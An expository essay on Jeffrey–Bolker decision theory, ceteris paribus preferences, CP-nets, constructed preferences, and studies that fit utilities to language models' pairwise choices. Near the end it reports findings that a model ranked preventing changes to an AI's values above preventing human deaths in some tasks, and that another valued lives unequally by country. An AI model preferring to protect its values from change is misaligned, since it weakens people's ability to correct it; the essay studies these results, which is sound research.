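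The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy justifies the first property with coins. We can split any proposition in two according to how some coin would land if someone tossed it. Suppose someone in the painting example tosses a coin every day for ever. The four rows become eight propositions after one toss and 4,096 after ten, and the splitting never ends. Because the algebra is complete, it contains a conjunction of all the results in an endless sequence. But the credence of that conjunction would have to be smaller than ½ⁿ for every n, so it would be zero, and the theory identifies such propositions with F. The algebra therefore contains no proposition that describes a single world.

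The agent must have a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of all the propositions except F. Continuity concerns infinite chains of propositions that become either more specific at every step or less specific at every step. Roughly, if the limit of a chain ranks strictly between two propositions, every member of the chain must also rank between them from some point on.

Two further axioms are distinctive of the theory. The first, averaging, applies to propositions A and B that can't both be true. If A is better than B, "A or B" must rank between them, and if they are equally good, "A or B" must be just as good. The news that the picnic would be in Alder Park or Buckeye Park was an example.

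Averaging is weaker than the independence axiom, which lets a theorist mix two prospects in any proportion. Under averaging, A and B keep the probabilities the agent already gives them. Allais's preferences violate independence but don't directly conflict with averaging.

Impartiality is harder to grasp. Suppose a parcel may arrive on Monday (credence 0.2) or Tuesday (credence 0.1), and both outcomes are worth 4 to the agent. It may also arrive on Wednesday with a free frame (credence 0.2), an outcome worth 10. "Monday or Wednesday" is then worth (0.8 + 2)/0.4 = 7, while "Tuesday or Wednesday" is worth (0.4 + 2)/0.3 = 8. The agent prefers the second because Tuesday is less likely than Monday, so it lowers the average less. If Monday and Tuesday were equally likely, she would be indifferent.

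So we can test whether two equally good propositions are equally probable by joining each to a third proposition that is better or worse. Impartiality requires the result to be the same whichever third proposition we use. If she is indifferent when we join "Wednesday with a frame" to Monday and to Tuesday, she must also be indifferent when we join "the parcel never arrives" to each.

Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome also finds it unsatisfactory that we can explain the axiom only by assuming that the value of a disjunction is a probability-weighted average, which is part of what the theorem is supposed to prove. He adds that Savage's fourth postulate, which uses bets to compare probabilities, has exactly the same fault.

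### What the theorem gives

Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, supplied the mathematics. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, then applied it to Jeffrey's model. If an agent's ranking meets all these conditions, there are a probability measure P and a signed measure V such that, for any A and B other than F, she considers A at least as good as B if and only if

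V(A)/P(A) ≥ V(B)/P(B).

The desirability of A, Des(A), is V(A)/P(A), so V(A) is P(A) · Des(A). V is a signed measure, which adds up as probability does but can be negative. In the painting example, V(painting) is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and V(no painting) is 0.6 × 6.67 = 4, which add up to 5.6, the value of "anything at all". Broome regards V as a convenient construction, and we need not look for a third attitude, besides belief and desire, for it to measure.

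The same ranking can fit very different numbers, however. If we set the value of "anything at all" to 0, Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows us to replace P and Des with

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + c · Des(A)) and Des′(A) = Des(A)/(1 + c · Des(A)),

for any constant c that keeps 1 + c · Des(A) above zero for every A. We can also multiply all the desirabilities by a positive number. The following table subtracts 5.6 from the original utilities of the painting example and then uses c = 0.15.

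| Proposition | P | Des | P′ | Des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting, free of debt | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.166 | 2.65 |
| Painting, in debt | 0.3 | −3.6 | 0.138 | −7.83 |
| No painting, free of debt | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.68 | 1.76 |
| No painting, in debt | 0.1 | −5.6 | 0.016 | −35 |

Both pairs of columns rank all 15 propositions that aren't F in the same order, and they would still do so if we split the rows by coin tosses. But according to P, having the painting and being in debt is three times as likely as having it without debt, while according to P′ it is slightly less likely. The two sets of values differ in more than their zero and unit. In the original values, the increase from the second row to the third is three times the increase from the third to the first, while in the new ones it is about eleven times as large. The original values are also a sum of one value for the painting and one for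 freedom from debt, but the new ones are not. So an agent's ranking of propositions doesn't always determine even whether the values of the things she cares about add up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls this a fractional linear scale and notes that most expected utility theorists use an ordinary linear scale. Their theories determine the numbers more tightly because they use the agent's preferences about more things, including gambles that nobody could offer her. Jeffrey thought that avoiding such gambles was the main advantage of his theory, but avoiding them also makes its measurements looser.

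The exception is an agent whose desirabilities are unbounded both above and below. In that case c must be 0, because any other value would make 1 + c · Des(A) negative for some proposition A. The credences are then unique, and only the zero and the unit of desirability are arbitrary. To get unique credences for other agents, James Joyce suggests adding conditions on which propositions the agent finds more probable, and Richard Bradley extends the algebra to include "if" propositions.

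Joyce thinks a ranking shouldn't be expected to determine credences by itself. This seems right, so the problem is less serious for someone describing her own values than for an economist who looks only at her choices. She can say that she thinks a painting is more likely with debt than without it, which excludes P′.

### Getting worlds back

Bolker's theory doesn't assume that worlds exist, but we can construct them from propositions. For every proposition in the algebra, we choose either it or its negation, so that no finite set of choices is contradictory. The chosen propositions form an ultrafilter, which specifies a world as completely as the algebra allows. *Finitely additive measures on Boolean algebras* (2025) describes an ultrafilter as essentially a measure that takes only the values 0 and 1. Such a measure is like the credences of someone who has no doubts. Stone's representation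 theorem then lets us treat each proposition as the set of ultrafilters that contain it.

So sets of points can represent the propositions after all, even though no proposition picks out a single point. To give the points utilities as well, we need P and V to be countably additive. This means that their values for an endless list of incompatible propositions add up to their value for the disjunction of the whole list. The rest of the derivation is standard measure theory:

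1. By the Loomis–Sikorski theorem, each proposition corresponds to a set of points, and two sets count as the same proposition if they differ only by a negligible set.
2. We transfer P and V to these sets. Both give every negligible set the value 0.
3. By the Radon–Nikodym theorem, there is then a function u on the points such that V(A) = ∫ u dP, where the integral runs over A.
4. Dividing by P(A) gives Des(A) = (1/P(A)) ∫ u dP, again over A.

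The last line is Jeffrey's rule with an integral in place of a sum. Each of the agent's desirabilities is an average of u, just as it would be if she had started with a utility function over worlds.

Even with P and V fixed, the function u is not quite unique. Suppose a pointer will stop somewhere between 0 and 1, with every position equally likely, and stopping at x is worth 10x to the agent. "Between 0.2 and 0.4" is then worth 3. If we change the utility of stopping at exactly 0.3 from 3 to minus a million, the averages over all intervals stay the same. The same is true if we change the utility of every fraction between 0 and 1 at once, because the fractions together have probability zero. In an atomless algebra, every single point has probability zero. The agent's attitudes therefore determine u only up to a set of probability zero, so they don't determine the value of any single world.

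A description can still come very close to picking out a single world. The desirability of "between 0.29 and 0.32" is 3.05, that of "between 0.299 and 0.302" is 3.005, and the values approach 3 as the interval shrinks around 0.3. More generally, if a sequence of ever finer partitions eventually includes every distinction in the algebra, the desirability of a world's description approaches the world's utility, u, as we add detail, except for worlds in a set of probability zero. On this view, the utility of a world is the limit of the values of longer and longer descriptions, so nobody has to evaluate the world in one step.

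This would not satisfy someone who values one exact history far above all the histories that closely resemble it. But in an atomless algebra she can't give that history positive credence, and no act of hers could raise its probability above zero, so the extra value she places on it would never affect her choices.

Broome concludes that in this theory no proposition has a value that is independent of the agent's credences. That seems too strong. In the painting example with daily coin tosses, we can keep splitting "painting, free of debt" for ever, but every part is still worth 10 because the agent doesn't care about the coins. Their average is therefore 10 however she divides her credence among them. An atomless algebra guarantees that we can always split further, but not that anyone cares about the difference. Schwarz calls a proposition a complete outcome if it settles everything the agent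 cares about, and whether she has any complete outcomes depends on her desires.

The coin tosses are also less special than they look. A measure algebra is a complete algebra with a probability measure that is zero only for F. *Complete Boolean Algebras* presents a theorem that essentially the only type of measure algebra without atoms is the product measure algebra, and an endless series of independent coin tosses produces the simplest example of that type.

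### A utility that no program can compute

A utility function on worlds may exist even if no one can calculate it. Demski (2020) builds an argument for Jeffrey's approach around this point in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He argues against a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that worlds are, more or less, physical configurations of the universe, that a rational agent's preferences are a function from these worlds to numbers, and that a computer program could calculate that function.

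An agent presumably has to use its utility function somehow, so requiring that a program can calculate the function seems modest. The program receives a complete description of a world, written as an endless string of 0s and 1s, and a margin of error. It must print a number within that margin of the world's utility and then stop. By then it has read only finitely many digits, so the digits it hasn't read must make almost no difference to the utility.

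Demski's example is an agent with a button. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, one for each day, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and 0s on all the others. If the agent never presses it, the string is all 0s. Suppose a program could calculate the utility of any such string to within 1. Given the string of all 0s, it would have to print a number close to −10 after reading finitely many digits, say a million. Given a million 0s followed by a 1, it would read the same digits and print the same number, although the correct answer is 10. The same argument works for any number of digits, so no such program exists.

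The agent can nevertheless keep track of its expected utility. In Demski's version, it has credence 1/2 that it will never press the button and credence 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ that it will press it on day t, which gives 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second, and so on. At first, its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. After n days without a press, its credence that it will ever press the button is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). Its expected utility falls to −3.33 after one day, −6 after two and about −9.98 after ten. A pocket calculator can do this. (The agent would of course press the button at once, since that guarantees 10.)

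These preferences also satisfy Bolker's continuity condition. The propositions "no press by day 1", "no press by day 2" and so on form a chain whose limit is "never", and their values approach −10, the value of "never". The utility of single histories is discontinuous, however, because two histories can match for a million days and still differ in utility by 20.

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the post and discussed it with Demski, considers such jumps strange and poorly motivated. She points out that an agent with discontinuous utilities may have no best policy at all. Suppose pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n. Pressing a day later is then always better, but never pressing is the worst option. Demski replies that an agent could aim to keep its losses small instead of seeking a perfect policy. He wants the theory to allow every coherent preference, so that it doesn't exclude some that people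 actually have.

Kosoy's other objection is a counterexample. Suppose someone picks a computer program by tossing a coin for each of its digits, and the button goes down on day n if and only if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of any finite stretch of this history, because only finitely many digits can affect the first n steps. But the probability that the button ever goes down is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program ever stops, and no program can calculate it as accurately as we like.

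Chaitin's constant is the probability that a program whose binary digits are chosen at random eventually stops. If we could compute its digits, we could find out whether any given program ever stops. For example, a particular program of 20 digits comes up with probability 1/2²⁰. We would run all programs side by side until the total probability of those that had stopped was less than 1/2²⁰ below Chaitin's constant. If our program was still running, it could never stop, because adding its probability would make the total too large. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it stops, so no method can compute all the digits of Chaitin's constant.

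The agent's expected utility is therefore uncomputable in Kosoy's case, and remains so after any number of days without a press. Replacing worlds with propositions makes some uncomputable values manageable, as Demski's example shows, but it can't do so in general. Demski hopes logical induction will do more, though Kosoy remains unconvinced. Logical induction improves credences about mathematical questions over time, so that no simple betting strategy can keep making money from them. But Demski accepts that it doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about which programs stop. If delay has some benefit, an agent that uses logical induction may put off pressing the button for ever while always believing that it will eventually do so.

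A weaker requirement would cover both examples. In the discussion of Demski's post, AlexMennen describes functions for which a program can print a sequence of estimates that approach the right value, with no way to tell how close each estimate is. For a complete history of the button, the program prints −10 every day until it finds a 1, and prints 10 from then on. For Kosoy's random program, it prints the total probability of all the programs that have stopped so far. Mennen doubts that we should accept such utility functions, and an agent that needs to decide today gets little help from an estimate that may still be far off.

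Another reader, zulupineapple, objects that Demski chose a bad description of the worlds. He argues that if only the button matters, two worlds are enough, one where the agent presses it and one where it never does, and the utility function is trivial to compute. Demski answers that an agent can observe only whether it has pressed the button so far, so two worlds can't represent its evidence. He also considers starting every string with an extra digit that is 1 if the button is ever pressed. This makes the utility computable, but it creates a string that starts with 1 and continues with 0s forever, which describes no world.

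Demski later conceded that he had merged three separate points and set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". The first two are that we can define beliefs on propositions without assuming worlds, and that we can do the same for utility. Neither depends on the button, and Bolker had established both by 1967. The third is that uncomputable utilities look strange if utility is a function of worlds, but more natural if an agent has only expectations about propositions. Only this third point is about computation, and Kosoy's counterexample limits how much we can conclude from it.

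There is also a simpler reason to think that agents don't need to calculate the utility of a world. As johnswentworth remarks in the same discussion, a general can often tell that a move will improve his side's chances without being able to calculate the probability of victory. Demski objects that programs such as AlphaGo learn to estimate the value of a position from feedback, which requires someone or something to evaluate the final result. Anyone can score the final position in Go, but the agent with the button never reaches the end of its history.

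### An agent that is part of its world

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) defend Bolker's and Jeffrey's framework for a different reason in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. They argue that because an agent is a physical part of the world it thinks about, a model of its attitudes should meet two conditions. Richness requires the model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about itself, such as "I will pick up the pen". Austerity requires the model to leave out anything the agent considers impossible.

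Savage's theory fails both tests, because the agent has no credence about what she will do and must rank acts that nobody could perform. Jeffrey's theory has neither problem. This advantage doesn't settle whether she should choose acts by the evidential or the causal rule, since both rules can use the same algebra.

A reader of the post by Herrmann and colleagues replies that Savage's theory can be rich too, if we broaden the meanings of "state", "act" and "consequence" so that a state doesn't have to be a literal state of the world and an act doesn't have to be an external action. This change may answer the complaint about richness, but it doesn't help with austerity, because the agent must still rank every function from the new states to the new consequences. The same reader thinks that Jeffrey's theory requires more of the agent, since she has to supply a structured set of propositions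 as well as a ranking. It does require a lot of structure, including infinitely many distinctions that no one could list.

Events of probability zero create a more serious problem. Another reader observes that a constant of nature may have any value within some range, so each exact value has probability zero, yet one of them is correct. Bolker's averaging axiom rules out such propositions. If B has probability zero and A is better than B, Jeffrey's rule makes "A or B" exactly as good as A, but the axiom requires it to be worse. So the algebra can include "the constant is between 0.29 and 0.31" but not "the constant is exactly 0.3".

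The two conditions seem to conflict here. The agent can understand the second proposition and thinks it might be true, so richness would require including it, but a theory that gives every possible proposition a positive probability must leave it out. One could argue that nobody meaningfully considers an infinitely precise value, since no measurement could confirm it. This is plausible for constants of nature, but less so for someone who wonders whether a button will stay unpressed forever and gives that possibility probability zero.

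Austerity also restricts thought about what might have been. Suppose someone enters one of two rooms, finds nothing, and learns that the other contained $100. She may say that she should have entered the other room, even though she is now certain that she didn't. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the useful part of this thought is a lesson for similar choices in future. They accept that not every such thought can be rewritten as a lesson. For example, if a coin toss decided who received a kidney, a patient who values having had a fair chance cares about how the coin could have landed, even if no one will toss it again.

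A longer dispute concerns the word "today". One reader describes a seven-day experiment in which one of two envelopes holds the money and the agent forgets each day's events before the next. If she always picks envelope 1, it holds the money on only one day in seven. If she concludes that she should pick envelope 2 instead, envelope 1 holds the money on six days in seven. The reader argues that no credence in "the money is in envelope 1 today" can be right, because the sentence is true on some days of the experiment and false on others, and so isn't a proper proposition. Herrmann and colleagues reply that "today" first needs a precise meaning, perhaps using centred worlds, but the reader rejects those too.

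The problem in this example seems to come at least partly from the agent's influence on where the money is, and not only from the word "today". The probability that the money is in envelope 1 is 1/7 if she always picks envelope 1 and 6/7 if she always picks envelope 2, so no single credence suits both policies. Jeffrey's framework can express a conditional credence for each policy, because the policies are propositions in the same algebra as the position of the money.

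In a further comment, a reader questions the need for Bolker's theorem and suggests taking the usual rules of probability and Jeffrey's averaging formula as axioms, instead of deriving credences and desirabilities from a ranking. This gives up a way to define belief and desire in terms of preference, which economists wanted from the theorem. But it doesn't have to assume impartiality or an atomless algebra, it avoids the ambiguity between P and P′, and it applies to the painting table as it stands, with its four rows and sixteen propositions.

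## What do stated preferences reveal about the value of worlds?

Whether we derive desirabilities from a ranking or start with them, we usually find out a particular person's desirabilities by asking her what she prefers. Her answers compare outcomes that she has only partly described. If she says "I prefer a painting to a bare wall", she doesn't say whether she has debts in either case, so we can't tell which worlds with a painting she is comparing with which worlds without one.

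The agent with the painting assigns 10 to a painting without debt, 2 to a painting with debt, 8 to a bare wall without debt and 0 to a bare wall with debt. If she says she prefers having a painting, she can't mean that every world with a painting is better than every world without one, since 2 is less than 8. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, show that this reading would also stop people from stating most trade-offs. Suppose someone considers every well-paid job at least as good as every badly paid one, and every job with short hours at least as good as every job with long hours. The first preference makes a well-paid job with long hours at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours, and the second makes it no better. The two jobs must therefore be equally good, so this person can't add that they care more about money than hours.

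### Which worlds does the sentence compare?

On Jeffrey's theory, the sentence compares averages. The agent prefers a bare wall, which averages 6.67 for her, to a painting, which averages 4 because paintings tend to come with debts.

Osherson and Weinstein (2014), in *Deontic modality based on preference*, use single worlds instead. To compare A with B, an agent imagines a situation in which A is true and which otherwise differs little from her own, then does the same for B, and asks which situation has the higher utility. A selection function makes the choice, as in Bjorndahl and Halpern's model. If s(w, A) is the world it picks for A when w is actual, she prefers a painting in w when

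u(s(w, painting)) > u(s(w, bare wall)).

In one class of their models, the chosen world can't change more basic facts than necessary, so hanging or removing a painting leaves the agent's debts as they are. If she is free of debt, she compares a utility of 10 with the painting to 8 without it. If she is in debt, she compares 2 to 0. She prefers the painting either way. Under a different notion of similarity, the nearest world with a painting can include a loan. If she is free of debt, she then compares 2 with the painting to 8 without it, and prefers not to have it.

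The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave a third reading in *The Logic of Preference* (1963), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) explains in terms of changes. Someone who prefers a painting to a mirror would rather lose the mirror if she has both. If she has only the painting, she would rather keep it than exchange it for the mirror, and if she has only the mirror, she would like to exchange it for the painting. If she has neither, she would rather get the painting. Von Wright also required the preference to hold whatever else is true, provided that everything else is the same on both sides. For the painting and the bare wall, this means comparing 10 with 8 and 2 with 0. The painting has the higher value both times, so the agent prefers it "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*.

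Doyle and Wellman, who are computer scientists, turned this into a definition. A is at least as good as B if w is at least as good as v whenever

- A is true and B false in w,
- B is true and A false in v, and
- w and v are the same in other respects.

An equivalence relation defines "the same in other respects", and the relation can change with the propositions being compared. Here, two worlds count as the same in other respects if the agent has the same debts in both.

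The most-similar-worlds reading and the *ceteris paribus* reading give the same result for this agent as long as her debts stay fixed. They differ for the agent who is embarrassed to have a painting while she owes money, and so assigns −1 to having both a painting and debt.

| Reading | Original agent prefers | Embarrassed agent prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | Bare wall (6.67 to 4) | Bare wall (6.67 to 1.75) |
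| Most similar worlds, debts unchanged | Painting | Painting if free of debt, bare wall if in debt |
| Other things being equal | Painting | Neither |

A stated preference can also be read as holding "all other things being normal", which *Modal Logic for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy) distinguishes from "all other things being equal". Someone who prefers red wine to white doesn't mean to include poisoned red wine, and may be thinking only of normal wine. If we take the normal case to be the most probable one, the agent normally has debts when she has a painting and none when she doesn't. She is then comparing 2 with the painting to 8 without it, so she prefers not to have the painting.

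The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson covers many such readings with one scheme in *What is ceteris paribus preference?*. He starts from preferences among "contextually complete alternatives", which settle everything relevant in the context. A function then selects the pairs of alternatives that matter for comparing A with B. A is at least as good as B if, in every selected pair, the alternative representing A is at least as good as the one representing B. People who disagree about what a speaker meant are then disagreeing about which pairs to select.

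The *ceteris paribus* reading has two odd consequences. First, if the agent could only have a painting with debt or a bare wall without debt, no two possible worlds would differ in the painting alone. With no pairs to compare, Doyle and Wellman's definition would be satisfied in both directions, and the painting and the bare wall would count as equally good, though the painting is worth 2 and the bare wall 8. Second, a proposition is always exactly as good as a more specific version of itself, because there are again no pairs to compare. Nobody could prefer "a painting and freedom from debt" to "freedom from debt", although on Jeffrey's reading this is an ordinary preference, of 10 over 8.33.

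Even so, the *ceteris paribus* reading seems the most useful one for learning about worlds. The average mixes utilities with credences, while "a painting is better, other things being equal" implies two comparisons of utilities and nothing about how probable debt is. People also often speak this way. Hansson once told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant a round table of much the same height, wood and price as the square one, not just any round table.

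### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, builds a ranking of complete outcomes from statements like Hansson's. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, intend it for computer programs that help people make decisions, whose users may lack the patience or ability to state utilities. The program asks two questions about each attribute:

1. Which other attributes can affect your preferences about this one?
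2. For each combination of values of those attributes, how do you rank the values of this one, other things being equal?

In one of their examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whatever the wine. He prefers white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. These statements are enough to rank all four dinners:

fish soup, white wine > fish soup, red wine > vegetable soup, red wine > vegetable soup, white wine

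The middle step follows from the stated preference about soup, because both dinners have red wine. The wrong soup with the right wine therefore ranks below the right soup with the wrong wine, even though nobody asked the diner which mistake matters more.

Adding a choice of main course gives eight dinners and 28 pairs. The diner prefers meat to fish, and wants fish soup if the main course is meat but vegetable soup if it is fish. The network now ranks every pair except one: meat with vegetable soup and white wine, against fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The first dinner goes against his preferences about soup and wine, and the second only against his preference about the main course. His statements don't imply which is worse.

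In the original painting example, the agent's preference about the painting doesn't depend on whether she is in debt, and her preference about debt doesn't depend on whether she has the painting. She says that a painting is better than a bare wall and that no debt is better than debt. In the network, "painting, free of debt" ranks highest and "no painting, in debt" ranks lowest, but "painting, in debt" and "no painting, free of debt" can't be ranked against each other. She has to compare those two outcomes when she considers borrowing money for a painting.

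The embarrassed agent's preferences are more complicated, yet her network has no gap. She always prefers to be free of debt. She prefers a painting when she is free of debt and a bare wall when she isn't. Her statements imply

painting, free of debt > no painting, free of debt > no painting, in debt > painting, in debt,

which matches her utilities of 10, 8, 0 and −1. Dependence between attributes helps here because it links outcomes that independent statements would leave apart.

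With many independent attributes, a CP-net leaves most pairs of outcomes unranked. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs. If the preference on each attribute doesn't depend on the others, the network ranks a pair only when one outcome is at least as good on every attribute, which holds for 58,025 pairs, or about 11%. An additive utility function would compare every pair using eleven numbers, but people would have to say how much each attribute matters, which a CP-net doesn't require.

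Finding the best outcome is easy even when the ranking leaves some pairs of outcomes uncompared, as long as the dependence between attributes isn't circular. A program starts with the attributes that depend on nothing and gives each its best value, then chooses the best values for the attributes that depend on them. If some values are already fixed, it keeps them and finds the best way to complete the rest. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this method to display medical records. The physician states how the images and notes should appear, and the program rearranges them to fit what the reader has chosen to see.

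People can go wrong when they say they don't mind about something. Suppose a woman doesn't mind whether her wall is light or dark, but wants the picture frame to match it. If we take her indifference to hold with everything else equal, including the frame, her statements form a circle:

- A light wall with a light frame is better than a light wall with a dark frame, because it matches.
- A light wall with a dark frame is as good as a dark wall with a dark frame, because she doesn't mind about the wall.
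- A dark wall with a dark frame is better than a dark wall with a light frame, because it matches.
- A dark wall with a light frame is as good as a light wall with a light frame, because she doesn't mind about the wall.

No ranking satisfies all four statements. What she probably meant is that the two matching combinations are equally good.

### Do people have values for the whole?

All these methods assume that the person has preferences among complete outcomes and that her answers reflect them. To test how people value combined goods, Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students to imagine shopping for dinnerware in a clearance sale, at a store where sets usually cost between $30 and $60. The smaller set had eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of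 them broken, so it had 31 intact pieces. Some students saw only one set and others saw both, and all stated the most they would pay.

| | Larger set (31 intact, 9 broken) | Smaller set (24 intact) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one set | $23.25 | $32.69 |
| Students who saw both sets | $32.03 | $29.70 |

Students who saw only the larger set offered $9.44 less on average than those who saw only the smaller one, even though a buyer could throw the broken pieces away and keep seven extra cups and saucers. The trouble of throwing them away can't explain the difference, because students who saw both sets offered more for the larger one.

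Hsee argues that people who judge one thing alone rely on whatever is easy to evaluate. Few students know what 31 pieces of dinnerware are worth, but they can easily see that a set with nine broken pieces is flawed. He found the same pattern with ice cream. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for eight ounces in a ten-ounce cup and $2.26 for seven ounces overfilling a five-ounce cup. Those who saw both servings offered more for the larger one.

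Spiller and Ariely (2018), in *How does the perceived value of a medium of exchange depend on…*, found a related effect with things like money, which are valuable for what one can get with them. In two experiments with 2,205 participants in total, adding a less attractive set of uses lowered the value people saw in such a thing, even though an extra use can't make it less valuable, because the owner can ignore it.

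We would expect this if people averaged the uses. Suppose a voucher is worth $50 to someone if she spends it in a bookshop and $20 if she spends it in a shoe shop. If a coin toss decided where she could spend it, Jeffrey's rule would correctly give its value as $35, but if she can choose, it is worth $50.

### Constructed preferences and noisy answers

Hsee concludes that preferences are "constructed ad hoc" and depend heavily on the comparisons available at the time. Shafer also claims that people construct their preferences and probabilities, and many discussions of the disease problem take a similar view. If this is right, asking someone about her values partly creates them.

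The opposing view is that people have a stable ordering and report it imperfectly. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's model makes this precise. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x), but its utility on a given occasion is a random draw from a bell curve around that mean, with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If two means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the person chooses the better outcome about 76% of the time. If they differ by 2, she does so about 92% of the time. Inconsistent answers are therefore no proof that she lacks a stable ordering, and how often they occur helps to measure the gaps in it.

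Random errors can't explain the dinnerware prices, because they would largely cancel out in a group average. A defender of stable values also has to assume systematic errors. For example, students who saw only one set may not have known what it was worth and may have taken the broken pieces as a bad sign. Some of Hsee's remarks support this. He treats the number of intact pieces as the only thing that should matter to a buyer, and he expects people in the ice cream business, who know what an ounce is worth, to be less easily misled. So there seems to be an ordering of the sets that the students' prices failed to reflect.

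Other cases give more support to the view that preferences are constructed. In an earlier experiment by Hsee, one music dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and another had 10,000 entries and looked new. People who judged them together valued the larger one more, while people who judged them separately favoured the newer-looking one. Neither dictionary is better in every respect, so we can't assume that the joint judgement is correct. Hsee also points out that people usually use things one at a time, so separate judgements may predict their experience better. For example, a critic who compares two versions of a novel may recommend the version that ordinary readers would enjoy less, since they will read only one.

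These experiments are good evidence that people construct prices, but weaker evidence about how people value complete outcomes, because no participant considered one. Someone who imagined owning each dictionary for ten years, looking up words that weren't there or seeing the torn cover every day, might rank the two the same way however the question was asked. If her ranking still changed with the question, it would be hard to argue that she had a stable one all along.

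### Rankings by language models

Researchers have recently put such questions to language models. A model can answer many thousands of them, which makes Thurstone's formula easier to test. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to compare them in pairs. The prompt presents the two descriptions as observations about the world and asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and the model has to answer "A" or "B".

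Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and fitted Thurstone's formula to the combined answers. This treats order effects as noise, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent. The formula fit larger models better, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

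They also calculated exchange rates between goods. For each good they fitted a curve U(N) = a · ln N + b, where N is the quantity, then found the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, roughly ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan. Such ratios are sensitive to small errors. If two curves have the same slope a, a difference of 2.3a between their values of b produces a rate of ten to one, and increasing that difference by 0.7a doubles the rate.

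Later studies confirm that the choices are orderly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, including animals and policies, and these utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. But as the title indicates, a model that ranks texts consistently won't necessarily work harder for the outcomes it ranks highly.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model has to answer with a single token (a word or part of one), its choice rule is exactly a standard random utility model, the conditional logit. The model gives each label a score z and answers "A" with probability e^z(A) / (e^z(A) + e^z(B)). Such scores exist for any probability strictly between 0 and 1, so a good fit to one pair of options is no evidence of stable values. That evidence has to come from consistency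 across pairs. The paper found that the models' preferences rarely formed cycles and were coherent about economic content, but it distinguishes this coherence from being unaffected by economically irrelevant features of a question.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the ranking stays the same when the task changes. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The broad order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For example, the outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing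 a death in six of those regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video blog script, and in none otherwise.

The exchange rates varied more across the five tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. Trhlik and colleagues define the rate as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set at 0, so it can become huge when the second outcome has a utility close to 0. This may explain some of the extreme cases, but it is less likely to explain the median.

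These results count against the idea of one stable ordering plus random noise, because the changes followed a pattern. For example, comparisons that involved the Reddit task produced 39% larger shifts in rank than the others. In a separate experiment on countries, changing the task had far more effect than rewording the question. A high correlation across all 50 outcomes is weaker evidence of a stable ordering than it seems, since almost any sensible ranking will put a cure for Alzheimer's disease above a nuclear war. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that such utilities depend on the context in which they are measured. They leave open whether the task changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects.

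### What the short texts leave open

"You receive a pet parrot" doesn't specify whether you have a cage, a cat or an allergy to feathers. Thurstone's formula assumes that the model fills in such details in the same way, apart from random variation, whatever the parrot is compared with. It also assumes that the utilities of two outcomes vary independently, which is doubtful for outcomes of the same kind. If $100 has mean utility 1, $10,000 has mean utility 2 and both variances are 1, the formula predicts that a model will choose the $100 about 24% of the time. But if the variation came from uncertainty about how much money matters, both utilities would rise and fall together, and the model would always choose the $10,000.

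The prompt doesn't make clear which reading of "prefer" applies either. If the texts are observations, the natural reading is Jeffrey's, in which the model compares two pieces of news and averages over everything they leave open. This fits well with one of Mazeika and colleagues' results: in larger models, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the probability-weighted average of the utilities of particular candidates winning. But an exchange rate between lives reflects the model's values only if the comparison holds other things equal.

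The difference matters even for an agent that values all lives equally. Suppose the agent has independent credences of 0.9 that one patient will survive and 0.5 that a second will. If it learns that the first will survive, it expects 1.5 survivors. If it learns that the second will survive, it expects 1.9. It therefore prefers the second piece of news, and an observer might conclude that it cares more about the second patient.

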